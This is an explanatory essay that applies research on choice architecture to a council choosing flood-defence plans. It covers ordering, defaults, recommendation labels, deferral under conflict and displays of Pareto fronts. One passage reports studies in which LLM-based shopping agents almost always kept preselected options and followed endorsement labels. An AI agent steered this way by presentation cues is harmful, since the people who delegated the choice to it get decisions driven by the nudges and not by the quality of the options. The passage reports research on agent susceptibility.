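Five plans have 120 possible orders, but the town needs only five of them to put every plan in every position once: ABCDF, BCDFA, CDFAB, DFABC and FABCD. These five don't balance which plan follows which, since A comes just before B in four of them. If the town expects each plan to affect how people see the next one, it should draw a separate random order for each person.

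### One plan at a time or side by side

A council can consider each plan at a separate meeting (*separate evaluation*) or look at them all together (*joint evaluation*). The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed in 1996 that switching between the two can reverse people's preferences. Participants imagined that they were music students shopping for a second-hand music dictionary and said how much they would pay. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some participants saw both dictionaries, while others saw only one.

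| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Seen together | $19 | $27 |
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |

Hsee argues that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. People who saw only one dictionary therefore relied mostly on the cover. People who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries, and they gave that difference more weight.

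In the flood table, wetland is probably the hardest objective to judge without a comparison. Few councillors would know that losing 30 hectares is a lot until they saw that the other plans lose between 0 and 12. The number of homes protected is easier to judge because councillors know that 1,000 are at risk. Plan D could therefore look better presented alone than in the full table. This matters for designs such as davidad's, in which people vote on one plan against the status quo. Someone who must present a plan alone can at least state the best, worst and typical figures among the alternatives.

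Seeing plans side by side can also make people care too much about small differences. Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued in 2004 that people who compare options overestimate how much the differences will affect their happiness later, when they experience only one option. Residents may never notice that a wall is slightly less attractive than one the council rejected. If a feature matters only because of how people experience it, viewing each plan alone may be a better guide. But losing wetland harms wildlife whether or not residents can compare it with anything, so joint evaluation is more useful for that objective.

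### Plans with unlike features

Side-by-side comparison is easiest when options differ along one scale. John Gourville and Dilip Soman (2005) call such a set *alignable*. Three flood walls that differ only in height and cost are alignable, because a council can ask how much each extra metre is worth. The set is *non-alignable* if one plan includes a riverside park, another raises the main road and a third pays for flood-proof doors. Choosing the park means giving up the road and the doors entirely.

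In one of Gourville and Soman's experiments, people chose between two brands of microwave oven. One brand's share of choices rose when it added models that differed in capacity, but fell when it added models that each had a different special feature. The researchers attribute the fall to the greater effort of comparing unlike features and to the regret people expect to feel about the features they give up. The fall was smaller when the researchers simplified the information or let people reverse their choice.

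People also tend to give more weight to information that is available for every option. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Douglas MacPhillamy, people predicted which of two students would get better grades. They saw each student's scores on two tests, one that both students had taken and one that only that student had taken. The shared test influenced the predictions more. If every flood plan has a cost estimate but only one has an estimate of the jobs it would create, the council may give jobs too little weight.

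### Arranging the plans

Giving each councillor the plans in a different random order stops the same plan from always being first. Each councillor remains just as sensitive to order, and in a small council one plan could still come first more often than the others. Random orders also make discussion harder, because "the second plan" means something different to each person, though labelling each plan with a fixed letter solves most of that problem.

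Random order does more harm in long lists. Ursu estimated by simulation that ranking hotels by how well they suited customers would be worth an average of $28.69 more to each customer than Expedia's ranking. At least 40% of this gain came from making the search easier. Someone looking through 691 energy plans needs a useful order, but councillors can read all five flood plans. Requiring them to do so before they vote would keep them from stopping early, though it would take more of their time.

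Sorting the plans by an objective makes them easier to find and compare, and makes the reason for their order clear. But sorting by cost may suggest that cost matters most, and it puts the cheapest plan first, whereas sorting by homes protected puts D first. The council could agree on which objective to sort by before it sees the plans, or sort the table several ways. If the engineer puts a favourite first, the report should say so, because readers may take first place as a recommendation even if it isn't labelled as one.

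A table in a fixed format, already a remedy for framing effects, also makes unlike plans easier to compare and shows which estimates are missing. Those estimates may be expensive to produce or little better than guesses. The table can also leave out whatever is unique to a plan, such as the riverside park, because no other plan has a figure for it. A final column for other effects would include the park, but councillors would still have to decide how much it is worth.

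## Recommended labels and defaults

An engineer who favours plan C can list it first in the report, mark it "recommended", or persuade the council to adopt a rule that C goes ahead unless a member objects by the end of the month. Listing C first changes only its position, while the mark, a *recommended label*, shows the council which plan the engineer prefers. The rule makes C the default. Each device can be used alone, so a default plan can be listed last with no label. Proposers often combine them, though, which makes it hard to tell which one influenced a decision.

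### Why they work

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, discuss three ways in which a default can influence people:

- *Ease*: keeping the default takes less effort than choosing something else.
- *Endorsement*: people take the default as a sign of what the person who set it thinks they should do.
- *Endowment*: people treat the default as something they already have, and judge other options as gains or losses from it.

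A recommended label works mainly through endorsement, while first position, as with search results, can work through both endorsement and saved effort.

The endowment effect can keep a council on whichever plan it starts with. Suppose a council values each protected home at £60,000 but counts losses double. Plan B costs £15m more than Plan A and protects 300 more homes, which are worth £18m to the council. If A is the default, moving to B gains £18m of protection, but the extra £15m counts as a £30m loss, so the council stays with A. If B is the default, moving to A saves £15m, but the lost protection counts as £36m, so the council stays with B. A council that counted gains and losses equally would choose B whichever plan was the default.

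Jachimowicz and colleagues had two people rate how strongly each study they reviewed involved three mechanisms, ease, endorsement and endowment, to see which matter most. Defaults had larger effects when they suggested endorsement or endowment, but ease made no clear difference. But few of the studies varied ease much, and it can vary a lot outside the laboratory. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023), which covers many interventions besides defaults, found the largest effects among those that changed the effort required. Ease therefore probably matters when opting out is a real burden, as it might be for a councillor who has to object in public.

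### How strong are defaults?

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of opt-out designs, where people get an option unless they refuse it, and opt-in designs, where people must ask for it. The comparisons covered 73,675 people. Opt-out designs raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points when the choice was yes or no. In one workplace study they cite, employees were 50% more likely to join a retirement savings plan when enrolment was automatic.

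The results varied widely. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a significant increase, ten showed no significant effect and two showed a significant decrease. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases than for environmental choices. *The Limits of Defaults*, a 2021 paper by White and colleagues, reports four experiments in which defaults made people more likely to choose the preselected option when they had to decide quickly, but had little or no effect when they had longer. A council with a month to read the flood plans should therefore be less influenced by a default than one that receives them on the night of the vote.

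High uptake of a default option is also weak evidence that people want it, because uptake includes everyone who never considered the choice. If plan C is the default and no councillor objects, they may all support it, or they may not have read the report.

A default is one kind of *nudge*, a change in how options are presented that steers people without forbidding any option or greatly changing economic incentives. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled 447 effects of various nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. But published studies may be a biased sample, because researchers and journals favour statistically significant results.

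Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data by averaging several models of publication bias. Some estimate how much more likely significant results are to be published. Others test whether less precise studies report larger effects, which would happen if researchers published small studies only when the results were impressive.

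The table shows the estimates with 95% intervals. The last column shows the share of people who would choose an option under each effect d, if half would choose it anyway. The formula for this share, (1 + sin d) / 2, follows from the conversion that Jachimowicz and colleagues used for yes-or-no choices.

| Evidence | Effect (standard deviations) | Share choosing the option |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 0.68 (0.53 to 0.83) | 81% |
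| All nudges, uncorrected | 0.43 (0.38 to 0.48) | 71% |
| All nudges, corrected | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 52% |
| "Structure" nudges, uncorrected | 0.58 (0.50 to 0.66) | 77% |
| "Structure" nudges, corrected | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 56% |

Defaults belong to the "structure" group, which covers changes to how options are arranged. After correction, the data for this group fit an average effect of zero about as well as a positive one, and the interval includes both no effect and a fairly large one. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the estimated average effect rose to 0.23. They also point out that some nudges may work even if the average effect is zero.

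Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for publication bias in the studies of defaults and found, if anything, that large effects were missing. They advised caution about this result because one of their tests is unreliable when effects vary as much as these do.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoids much of the problem of selective publication by using the records of every trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural research in government. Nudges raised uptake by an average of 1.4 percentage points in 126 government trials with 23 million people, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. The typical academic trial had 484 people per group and could reliably detect only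 effects of 6.3 points or more, while the typical government trial had about 10,000 per group and could detect effects as small as 0.8 points.

But the 1.4-point figure is weak evidence about defaults. In their 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos explain that they excluded default changes from the comparison, and that the nudge units could seldom make such changes anyway. Most of the government nudges were things like simpler letters and reminders.

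The estimates therefore differ partly because they average different things. *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), a post on the research blog Data Colada, argues that averages like the 8.7 points are often meaningless because they combine results that are not comparable. For example, the average effect of a reminder letter and automatic pension enrolment would be a poor forecast for either.

The evidence that defaults can change choices is fairly strong, because so many of the direct comparisons point the same way. The evidence for any particular effect size is weak, because publication bias has probably inflated the 27 points to some extent and a council that reads and debates the plans differs from an employee who never returns a form.

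### Recommendation badges

Online shops use labels such as "best seller" or "expert recommended". Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested messages like these on 30 people, who each made 50 choices between two products. The message appeared under the first product, the second or neither, so the researchers could separate its effect from that of product order. Messages shifted choices by 9.9 percentage points, and product order shifted them by 4.

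The ten messages also included free shipping and a limited-time offer, so the 9.9 points are not purely an effect of endorsement. The study also had only 30 people using a research website, which is not enough to establish how much a badge changes sales in a real shop. Still, the result suggests that a label can matter more than position when people have only two options to read.

### Recommended options in coding tools

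AI coding assistants now routinely give users labelled options. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, has a tool for asking the user multiple-choice questions. According to Anthropic's documentation, the assistant can ask one to four questions at a time, each with two to four options, and often does so before proposing a plan. Developers who build on the tool can add an "Other" choice for typed answers.

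*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) reproduces the instructions that the model receives with this tool. Under these instructions, the model should list any option it recommends first and add "(Recommended)" to the end of its label. Each option also gets a short description, which can explain its tradeoffs. The user can always choose "Other".

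This design labels the recommended option and lists it first, but it has no default in the strict sense, because work pauses until the user answers. Under the same instructions, though, the model should not ask about choices that have a conventional answer. It should pick the obvious option, mention it and carry on. The options it picks this way work as defaults, since they stand unless the user notices and objects.

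Labelling the recommended option lets a programmer who trusts the assistant accept its suggestion quickly, and it is more honest than putting a favourite first without saying so. But if users usually accept the recommended option, nobody can tell from the records whether they chose it because of its label, position or quality.

### Separating the label from the position

A two-by-two experiment could separate these influences. Suppose an AI system prefers plan C to plan B. The researchers randomly decide whether each participant sees the "recommended" label on C, and separately whether C comes first or second. With invented results, the share choosing C might be:

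| | C first | C second |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 70% | 60% |
| No label | 56% | 50% |

The label adds 14 points when C is first and 10 when it is second, an average of 12. Putting C first adds 10 points with the label and 6 without it, an average of 8. A study that compared only the top-left and bottom-right cells would find a 20-point difference but could not show how much came from the label and how much from the position.

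The label's effect is also four points larger in first position than in second. To have an 80% chance of detecting this interaction between label and position, the researchers would need about 4,600 people in each cell, compared with about 130 for the label's average effect.

The system should choose its favourite before the randomisation so that the label is always truthful. If the researchers labelled plans at random, they would learn how people respond to a meaningless label. To add a true default, they would need to vary a third factor, whether C takes effect if the participant does nothing.

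*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) uses a similar design for a different question. Participants divided a pension among 11 products, saw an AI system's recommended split and could then revise their own. The researchers varied which of two models made the recommendation and whether it included a written rationale, to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the rationale.

### When following the label helps

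Whether a label improves decisions depends on how often the recommender is right and whether people can tell when it is wrong. Suppose a recommender is right 80% of the time and a person working alone is right 60% of the time, on questions with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, 100 questions divide up like this:

| | Recommender right | Recommender wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 48 | 12 |
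| Person wrong | 32 | 8 |

Someone who ignores the recommender gets 60 right, and someone who always follows it gets 80. *Selective following* means accepting the recommendation in some cases and rejecting it in others. A person who always knew when to accept it would get 92, missing only the eight questions that both the person and the recommender get wrong.

Real people fall short of that. They disagree with the recommender on 44 questions, and it is right on 32 of them. If a person accepts a share s of those 32 good recommendations and rejects a share r of the 12 bad ones, the number of right answers is

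48 + 32s + 12r

Someone who accepts 90% of the good recommendations and rejects 70% of the bad ones scores about 85, which is better than accepting every recommendation. Someone who accepts 70% of the good ones and rejects 60% of the bad ones scores about 78, which is worse than accepting everything, even though this person catches most of the errors. Because the recommender is usually right, being selective helps only if a person is at least 2.7 times as likely to reject a bad recommendation as a good one.

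The benefit also depends on whether the person and the recommender make different mistakes. If the person was wrong on every question the recommender got wrong, even perfect selection between their answers would give only 80 correct answers out of 100. If they never made the same mistake, it would give 100. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) told participants that the AI system was right 85% of the time, and that it could do well on images people find hard but miss some that look easy. Information like this helps people decide when to trust their own judgement.

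Showing a recommendation can also spread the system's errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring, some with AI suggestions and some without. When the AI was wrong, every group that saw its suggestions gave the same wrong answer significantly more often than people who saw none. Adding the system's written reasoning increased this overreliance, while highlighting the relevant text made no clear difference. The tutors copied fewer errors than the public, so expertise seems to help.

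People sometimes agree with a wrong recommendation by coincidence. In the example above, a person working alone gives the recommender's wrong answer on 8 of its 20 errors, or 40%. *From Text to Trust* (2025) allows for this by calculating how often people who never saw the recommendations would have agreed with the wrong ones. Only agreement above that level is evidence that the recommendation misled anyone.

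Plain lists have the opposite weakness. They hide the system's top answer, which makes users' choices worse when the system is clearly better than they are and they have no good way to spot its errors. In the emotion task with conformal lists, the classifier's top answer was right more often than the people who chose from its unranked lists, so a recommended label would probably have helped many of them.

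Accuracy alone may not show what a recommendation does. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) randomly assigned 290 people to work without AI, with one of three kinds of AI recommendation, or with AI-supplied evidence but no recommendation. They judged whether a theme was present in a text. As the title indicates, similar performance can conceal a difference in bias. The researchers measured this bias with the *decision criterion*:

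c = −0.5 × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Suppose one group finds the theme in 80% of the texts that contain it and in 40% of those that don't, while a second group finds it in 60% and 20%. If half the texts contain the theme, both groups are right 70% of the time. But the first group has a criterion of −0.29, so it leans towards "yes", while the second has a criterion of +0.29 and leans towards "no". A recommender could likewise make a council more willing to approve expensive plans without changing how many of its decisions turn out well.

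People may also have a reason to follow a recommendation without checking it. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) describes earlier research that treats overreliance partly as a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of verifying an answer against the ease of accepting it. Making the recommendation quicker to check could therefore help more than a warning to be careful. Some errors are easy to catch if the relevant limit is visible. *Is That Clear?* (2026) used recommendations written to match the user's stated preference but break a fixed requirement, such as a two-week installation when the deadline was one week away.

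For flood plans, the 80% and 60% have no obvious meaning, because the right plan depends on the council's priorities. The label should therefore include the weights used to choose the recommended plan. Councillors could also write down their own choice before they see the label, which preserves their independent judgement and shows how many of them changed their minds after seeing it.

### When the chooser is an AI agent

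A council might delegate the choice, or a first round of it, to an AI agent, but defaults and endorsements strongly influence agents too. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth et al., 2026), 3,600 agents based on six language models chose between pairs of groceries in a simulated shop. Without a nudge, they picked the target product about 50% of the time. When it was preselected, they kept it 92% of the time, or 86% with the models' reasoning set to high. When a label said other customers preferred it, they chose it 96% of the time, or 98% with high reasoning. *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch et al., 2026) repeated the experiment in November with three models that choose between options without generating text. These kept the default in 97.5% to 99.9% of choices and picked the endorsed product in 75% to 96%. Following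 a label about customer satisfaction can be sensible when nothing else separates two products, but a preselected box is much weaker evidence of quality. Anyone who asks an agent to compare flood plans should remove the labels and preselections first.

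## Hard tradeoffs and putting off the decision

A council comparing plans B and C may struggle to find a reason to choose either, because each is better on two of the four objectives. B costs less and takes two years less to build, while C protects 200 more homes and destroys slightly less wetland. A "recommended" label on one plan gives the council a reason to choose it.

*Reason-based choice* (1993), by Eldar Shafir, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, proposes that people often decide by looking for a reason that justifies one option over the others. A council comparing B with E has an obvious reason to choose B. When it compares B with C, every argument for one plan can be countered with an argument for the other, and the council may put off the vote or keep its existing defences.

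A council that chose by total value would not put off the decision. If it values each protected home at £80,000 and each hectare of wetland at £200,000, B has a surplus of £11m and C has £12.4m. It should choose C, or B if C is unavailable. Both are far better than doing nothing, so adding C to a menu with B gives the council no reason to do nothing. Shafir (2003) points out in *Context, conflict, weights, and identities* that people who maximise value have little reason to feel conflicted, because either one option is clearly better and the choice is easy, or the options are nearly equal and the choice hardly matters.

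### The deferral experiments

*Choice under Conflict* (Tversky and Shafir, 1992) tested whether people put off choices more when they lack a clear reason to pick one option. In one experiment, people looked through 12 gambles and were then offered two of them. They could pick one, or pay $1 to add a third at random from the list. Some faced a tradeoff, such as a 65% chance of $15 against a 30% chance of $35. Others had an easy choice, such as a 65% chance of $15 against the same chance of $14. People paid for another gamble 64% of the time when they faced a tradeoff and 40% of the time when the choice was easy. The $15 gamble was available either way, so people who maximised value would not have paid for another gamble more often when they faced a tradeoff.

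In another experiment, 80 students had earned $1.50 and could swap it for a prize. When the only prize was a metal pen, 25% kept the money. When they could have either the metal pen or a pair of plastic ones, 53% kept it. This violates regularity, but with about 40 students in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 48 percentage points.

In *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) found a similar pattern among professionals. They asked 287 family physicians about a patient with osteoarthritis. When one new drug was available, 72% prescribed it. When two were available, only 53% prescribed either.

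They also asked 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons which patient should have surgery first. When the choice was between a woman in her early fifties and a man in his seventies, 38% chose the man. When the list included a second woman very similar to the first, 58% chose him. These doctors could not defer the decision, but by choosing the man they could avoid choosing between the women. Ontario legislators were also more likely to keep every hospital open when they had two candidates for closure instead of one, though only 41 legislators answered.

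In *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, Dhar (1997) investigated what makes such choices hard. In the first study, 190 students considered buying products such as speakers and laptops. Adding a second, equally attractive product raised the share who bought nothing by 11 percentage points on average. It made little difference whether the products differed on two features or four, so the number of tradeoffs did not seem to be the problem. When the added product was clearly worse, the share who bought something rose by 14 points.

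Dhar ran a second study to test whether students had deferred because seeing two good products made them expect to find more good ones elsewhere. All 300 students saw the same five products before Dhar offered them one or two of the five, and the results were similar. Dhar concluded that people defer when options are close in overall attractiveness and they cannot tell which they prefer.

### Do the results hold up?

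The largest set of replications found little support for these effects. *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson, 2023) reanalysed published data and reported 40 new experiments with 26,703 people. The results cast doubt on the claims that people defer more when they face a tradeoff than when they have a single option or a clear winner, and on Mary Frances Luce's 1998 finding that people defer more when a tradeoff is difficult than when it is easy. Simonson had earlier helped to propose reason-based choice.

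The results with physicians have not replicated well either. *Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias* (Roswarski and Murray, 2006) found no overall effect of offering a second drug. Physicians who did not supervise students deferred more when they had two drugs, but differences between subgroups are weak evidence when there is no overall effect. *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite of the original effect in a randomised trial with 402 American physicians. One case updated the 1995 osteoarthritis case, and the other concerned a patient with back pain who wanted more opioids.

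| Study | Case | Chose a new drug when offered one | When offered two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redelmeier and Shafir | Osteoarthritis | 72% | 53% |
| Roswarski and Murray | Osteoarthritis | 54.5% | 56% |
| Altinger and colleagues | Osteoarthritis | 57.5% | 68% |
| Altinger and colleagues | Back pain | 30.5% | 56% |

The back-pain results don't fit random picking, which would also make physicians choose a drug more often from a longer list. The share who chose a drug stayed between 55% and 59% whether physicians saw two, three or four drugs, while random picking would have raised it from 67% to 80%. Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians grouped the similar drugs together and may have taken the longer list as an implicit recommendation. Listing three versions of a flood wall could likewise make a wall look like the expected answer.

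The evidence that a second good plan makes people put off a decision is therefore weak. It may have that effect on some people or in some decisions, but fear that the council will choose nothing is not a good reason for an engineer to hide plan C.

The theory also makes a prediction about choosing and rejecting. Shafir argued in 1993 that people look for strengths when they choose and weaknesses when they reject, so an option with many of both could be picked either way. In one problem, people decided a custody case between a parent who was average in every respect and one with marked strengths and weaknesses. When asked whom to award custody, 64% picked the second parent, and when asked whom to deny it, 55% picked the same one.

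In *Accentuation and compatibility*, Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021) repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two problems gave results similar to Shafir's, two gave opposite results and four showed no effect. In the custody problem, the figures were 54% and 47.5%. In *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, Shafir and Cheek (2024) note that the replication used the original descriptions. After an earlier failed replication, Shafir had argued that such descriptions may have changed in meaning since 1993.

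Chandrashekar and colleagues found more support for a different explanation, that people need more justification to choose than to reject and so give differences more weight when choosing. An option with many strengths and weaknesses then does better under "choose" if it is the better option overall, and worse if it is not. Reasons still matter in this account, but the effect of the wording varies from choice to choice. Asking the council which plan to drop instead of which to approve could help or hurt plan D, which protects the most homes and is worst on everything else.

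### Other reasons for avoiding a choice

A council that defers a decision may dislike all of its options. Su (2023), in a conference poster, found that the average value of the options predicted deferral better than their similarity did. Participants also differed widely, with 28 of the 45 deferring less than about a fifth of the time. The stakes may matter too, and *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (2015) treats importance as a separate cause from how close the options are.

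Some tradeoffs are painful even when one option is clearly better. Luce studied choices that force people to sacrifice something they care about, such as giving up safety to save money. A councillor may be fairly sure that B is the best plan but hate voting to leave 400 homes exposed. Urminsky and Kivetz argue that when a choice puts two of a person's goals in conflict, the person looks for a justification outside the tradeoff, and that having one matters more than the size of the benefit it describes.

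People may also refuse to make a tradeoff. Psychologists call the values that people will not trade *protected* or *sacred* values. In an experiment that Philip Tetlock and colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could pay for a transplant to save a boy's life or spend the money on other hospital needs. They thought less of an administrator who took a long time to decide, even one who saved the boy. When the choice was between two children's lives, they respected long deliberation.

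A councillor who feels this way about the wetland may find a price of £200,000 a hectare offensive, and more precise figures will not help. The engineer could treat the refusal as a fixed limit, which leaves only F and the existing defences. This councillor has already rejected B and C, but a vote to defer would hide that.

People also put off decisions to avoid regret and blame. Dhar cites research in which people preferred bad outcomes that came from doing nothing to bad outcomes that came from acting. If a new wall fails, residents know which councillors voted for it, but blame is harder to assign if the river floods while the council is still deliberating. Having to explain a decision does not always lead to delay, however. When students in Simonson's research expected others to evaluate their choices, they favoured options that were easy to justify.

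### When waiting makes sense

Waiting for information is worthwhile if

chance that it changes the choice × gain when it does > cost of the delay

Suppose there is a 10% chance that new flood maps will show C protects only 700 homes. C's surplus would then be £4.4m, £6.6m less than B's. Being able to switch to B in that case is worth 10% of £6.6m, or £660,000. If each month of delay costs £150,000 in expected flood damage, the council should wait for maps due in four months but not for maps due in six.

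If no new information is coming, the left side of the formula is zero and waiting only costs money. Tossing a coin between B and C would cost the council £700,000 on average compared with picking the better plan, which is less than five months of delay would cost.

But the council may not trust its own value of £80,000 a home. With wetland still valued at £200,000 a hectare, C is better than B only if protecting a home is worth more than £73,000. At £70,000 a home, B is better by £0.6m, and at £120,000, C is better by £9.4m. Settling the value of a home could be worth a lot, but a flood map can't settle it. The council needs to discuss its priorities, and adjourning without doing so would leave it just as unsure.

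### When the proposer also writes the reasons

If the council cannot find a reason to choose one plan over another, the proposer can supply one. An AI system might write that B is the only plan under £40m that protects more than half of the homes. It could just as truthfully write that C is the only plan that protects at least 800 homes and destroys less than ten hectares of wetland. Either statement could end the debate, but both depend on cutoffs that the system could have picked after choosing its favourite plan. Neither helps the council decide whether protecting 200 more homes is worth another £15m and two more years.

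If Urminsky and Kivetz are right that the mere presence of a justification matters, even a weak one could settle a difficult choice. The experiment with tutoring decisions also found that adding an AI system's written reasoning made people copy more of its errors. The council might therefore lose a useful warning. Its difficulty in finding a reason may have meant that the plans were about equally good or that it had not decided on its priorities.

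People do not always want an adviser who agrees with them, according to *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. One adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured and argued from those values. Another recommended the same option for different reasons. The third argued from the person's values but recommended the opposite option. For example, it might tell someone who valued friendship over achievement to miss a friend's party because overextending yourself harms a friendship.

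When people chose which adviser they would ask about a similar decision, they picked the third 40% of the time, the first 31% and the second 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative grounded in what they care about. But the first two advisers, who together received 60% of the choices, recommended the same option and may have split its support, as similar options often do. The researchers also inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire, so some people may have agreed with the "opposite" recommendation.

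Participants then considered handing over new tasks, such as apologising to someone, donating to charity or screening job candidates. The preference for the third adviser disappeared, perhaps partly because people could no longer see what the advisers would recommend. For the same six tasks, they declined all three AI advisers in 12% of cases when they would only consult one, and in 38% when it would act for them. All of these choices were hypothetical, and the study measured which adviser people wanted, so it does not show whether any adviser would improve a decision.

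Still, a council could ask an AI system to argue for both B and C from the council's own priorities. It could also ask at what point the answer changes. "C is better if protecting a home is worth more than £73,000" is more useful than a list of C's strengths, because it identifies the judgement the council has to make.

### Getting to a decision

*Stating priorities first* may help if the council states them as exchange rates. In one of Dhar's experiments, after people practised making money tradeoffs between the options, the closeness of the options had less effect on whether they deferred. But in another, rating how each feature affected their preference made students 17 percentage points more likely to defer, because the options then seemed more equal. So asking councillors how much the town would pay to protect one more home is probably better than asking them to rate every feature of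 every plan. The evidence is limited because both results come from a paper whose main finding later researchers have struggled to reproduce.

Offering *explicit ways of not choosing* makes a deferral more informative. In Dhar's first study, students could ask for more information or look for other products. When a second attractive pair of speakers was added, requests for information fell from 25% to about 10%, while the share who wanted to see other brands rose from 13% to nearly 40%. Requests for information barely changed for the other three products, but a single "defer" option would have hidden the difference for speakers. A council could vote separately on "none of these" and "gather more information". To keep the second from becoming an easy way to avoid deciding, anyone proposing it should say what information is missing, when it will arrive and how it could change the vote.

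*Splitting the decision into stages* can stop a divided majority from keeping defences that it wants to replace. Suppose four councillors want to keep the existing defences, three want B and two want C. In a single vote, the existing defences win with four votes out of nine. If the council first votes on whether to build, building wins by five to four, and the council can then choose between B and C. This works only if B's supporters would accept C and C's supporters would accept B. A councillor who would rather do nothing than build C cannot safely vote to build before knowing which plan will win.

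In Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions*, Redelmeier suggests a simpler check, which is to identify the second choice and verify that the first is better. A council about to keep its existing defences could compare them with only the alternative it likes best. If it prefers plan B to the existing defences, difficulty choosing between B and C is no reason to keep the existing ones.

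Deadlines can reduce deferral, but they may also change how people choose. In five studies, *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral* found that time pressure made people defer less only when the choice involved high conflict. It reduced deferral when the options shared weaknesses and had different strengths, but not when they shared strengths and had different weaknesses. Time pressure also made people rely more on rules that do not weigh strengths against weaknesses, so a rushed council, for example, might eliminate its best plan to reach a decision.

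A deadline weeks away gives people time to think, but they may not use it. An experiment by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch suggested that deadlines reduce procrastination, but *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (2026) did not reproduce its results. That research concerned finishing work, so it is only indirect evidence about choosing a plan. If the council is waiting for flood maps, it could schedule the vote for soon after the maps are due and decide in advance whether to vote without them if they are late.

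## Showing many objectives at once

A council can compare five flood plans in a small table. An optimisation program may produce hundreds, and unless someone first picks a few to stand for the rest, the council needs a way to see them all. A good display of a Pareto front lets people see:

- the range of each objective, such as costs from £20m to £60m
- which objectives conflict, as low cost does with protecting homes
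- where a small sacrifice buys a large gain (choosing C over D leaves 150 more homes exposed but saves £10m, a year and 22 hectares of wetland)
- which plans are alike, so that nobody spends an evening comparing near-duplicates.

### Why four objectives don't fit in one picture

With two objectives, a single curve can show all of this. If we plot cost on the horizontal axis and homes protected on the vertical axis, plans A, B, C and D lie along a rising line. The line flattens after B, the knee point, because protecting each additional home costs more from there on. Similar plans sit close together.

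A third objective usually turns the curve into a surface. On a flat screen, some points block others from view, and readers can't easily tell whether a point is low down or far back. *ParetoLens* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that a depth axis usually adds more distortion and mental effort than information. Varying the size and colour of the dots can let a three-dimensional chart show five objectives, but people judge size and colour less precisely than position.

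With four or more objectives, nobody can draw the whole front directly. Each display below splits the front into several pictures, does without the familiar axes, or discards some information.

### Tables with bars

The simplest display is a table with a bar behind each number. If the council sorts the flood table by cost, the order is A, B, F, C, D. The bars for homes then get longer down the page except at F, which protects fewer homes than the cheaper plan B. The wetland bars follow no clear pattern, though D's is very long.

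A table gives exact figures and needs little explanation. But sorting by one column can scramble the others, and similar plans may end up far apart. Long tables also need scrolling. *EventColumn* (2026) describes two programs that help. LineUp lets people sort and weight columns of bars, and Taggle can shrink each row to one pixel high, so hundreds fit on a screen.

### Scatterplot matrices

A scatterplot matrix draws one plot for every pair of objectives. For m objectives that takes m(m − 1)/2 panels, so four objectives need 6 and ten need 45. Each panel shows the shape of one tradeoff and any unusual plans. In the flood example, plan D would sit far from the others in every wetland panel.

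The matrix is much worse at showing how a plan does overall. Suppose three plans each score 0 on a different objective and 0.6 on the other two, and a fourth plan scores 0.5 on all three. In every panel, some other plan beats the fourth on both objectives shown. Yet no plan dominates the fourth across all three objectives, and it may well be the best compromise.

A matrix can also miss a conflict among three or more objectives. *A Technique Based on Trade-off Maps to Visualise and Analyse Relationships* (2025) describes a set of solutions in which no two objectives were strongly related, but no solution did well on more than two objectives.

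Highlighting a selected plan in every panel makes that plan easier to follow. In *An Exploratory Study on Visual Exploration of Model Simulations*, Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and colleagues (2019) watched 12 people, including four of the researchers, work in groups to explore models of winemaking and wheat growing, using a matrix with coloured selections. The wine model had 1,000 solutions and eight objectives, which makes 28 panels. The groups repeatedly refined their questions, branched into new scenarios and reviewed what they had found. The study did not measure whether they made good decisions.

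### Parallel coordinates and the order of the axes

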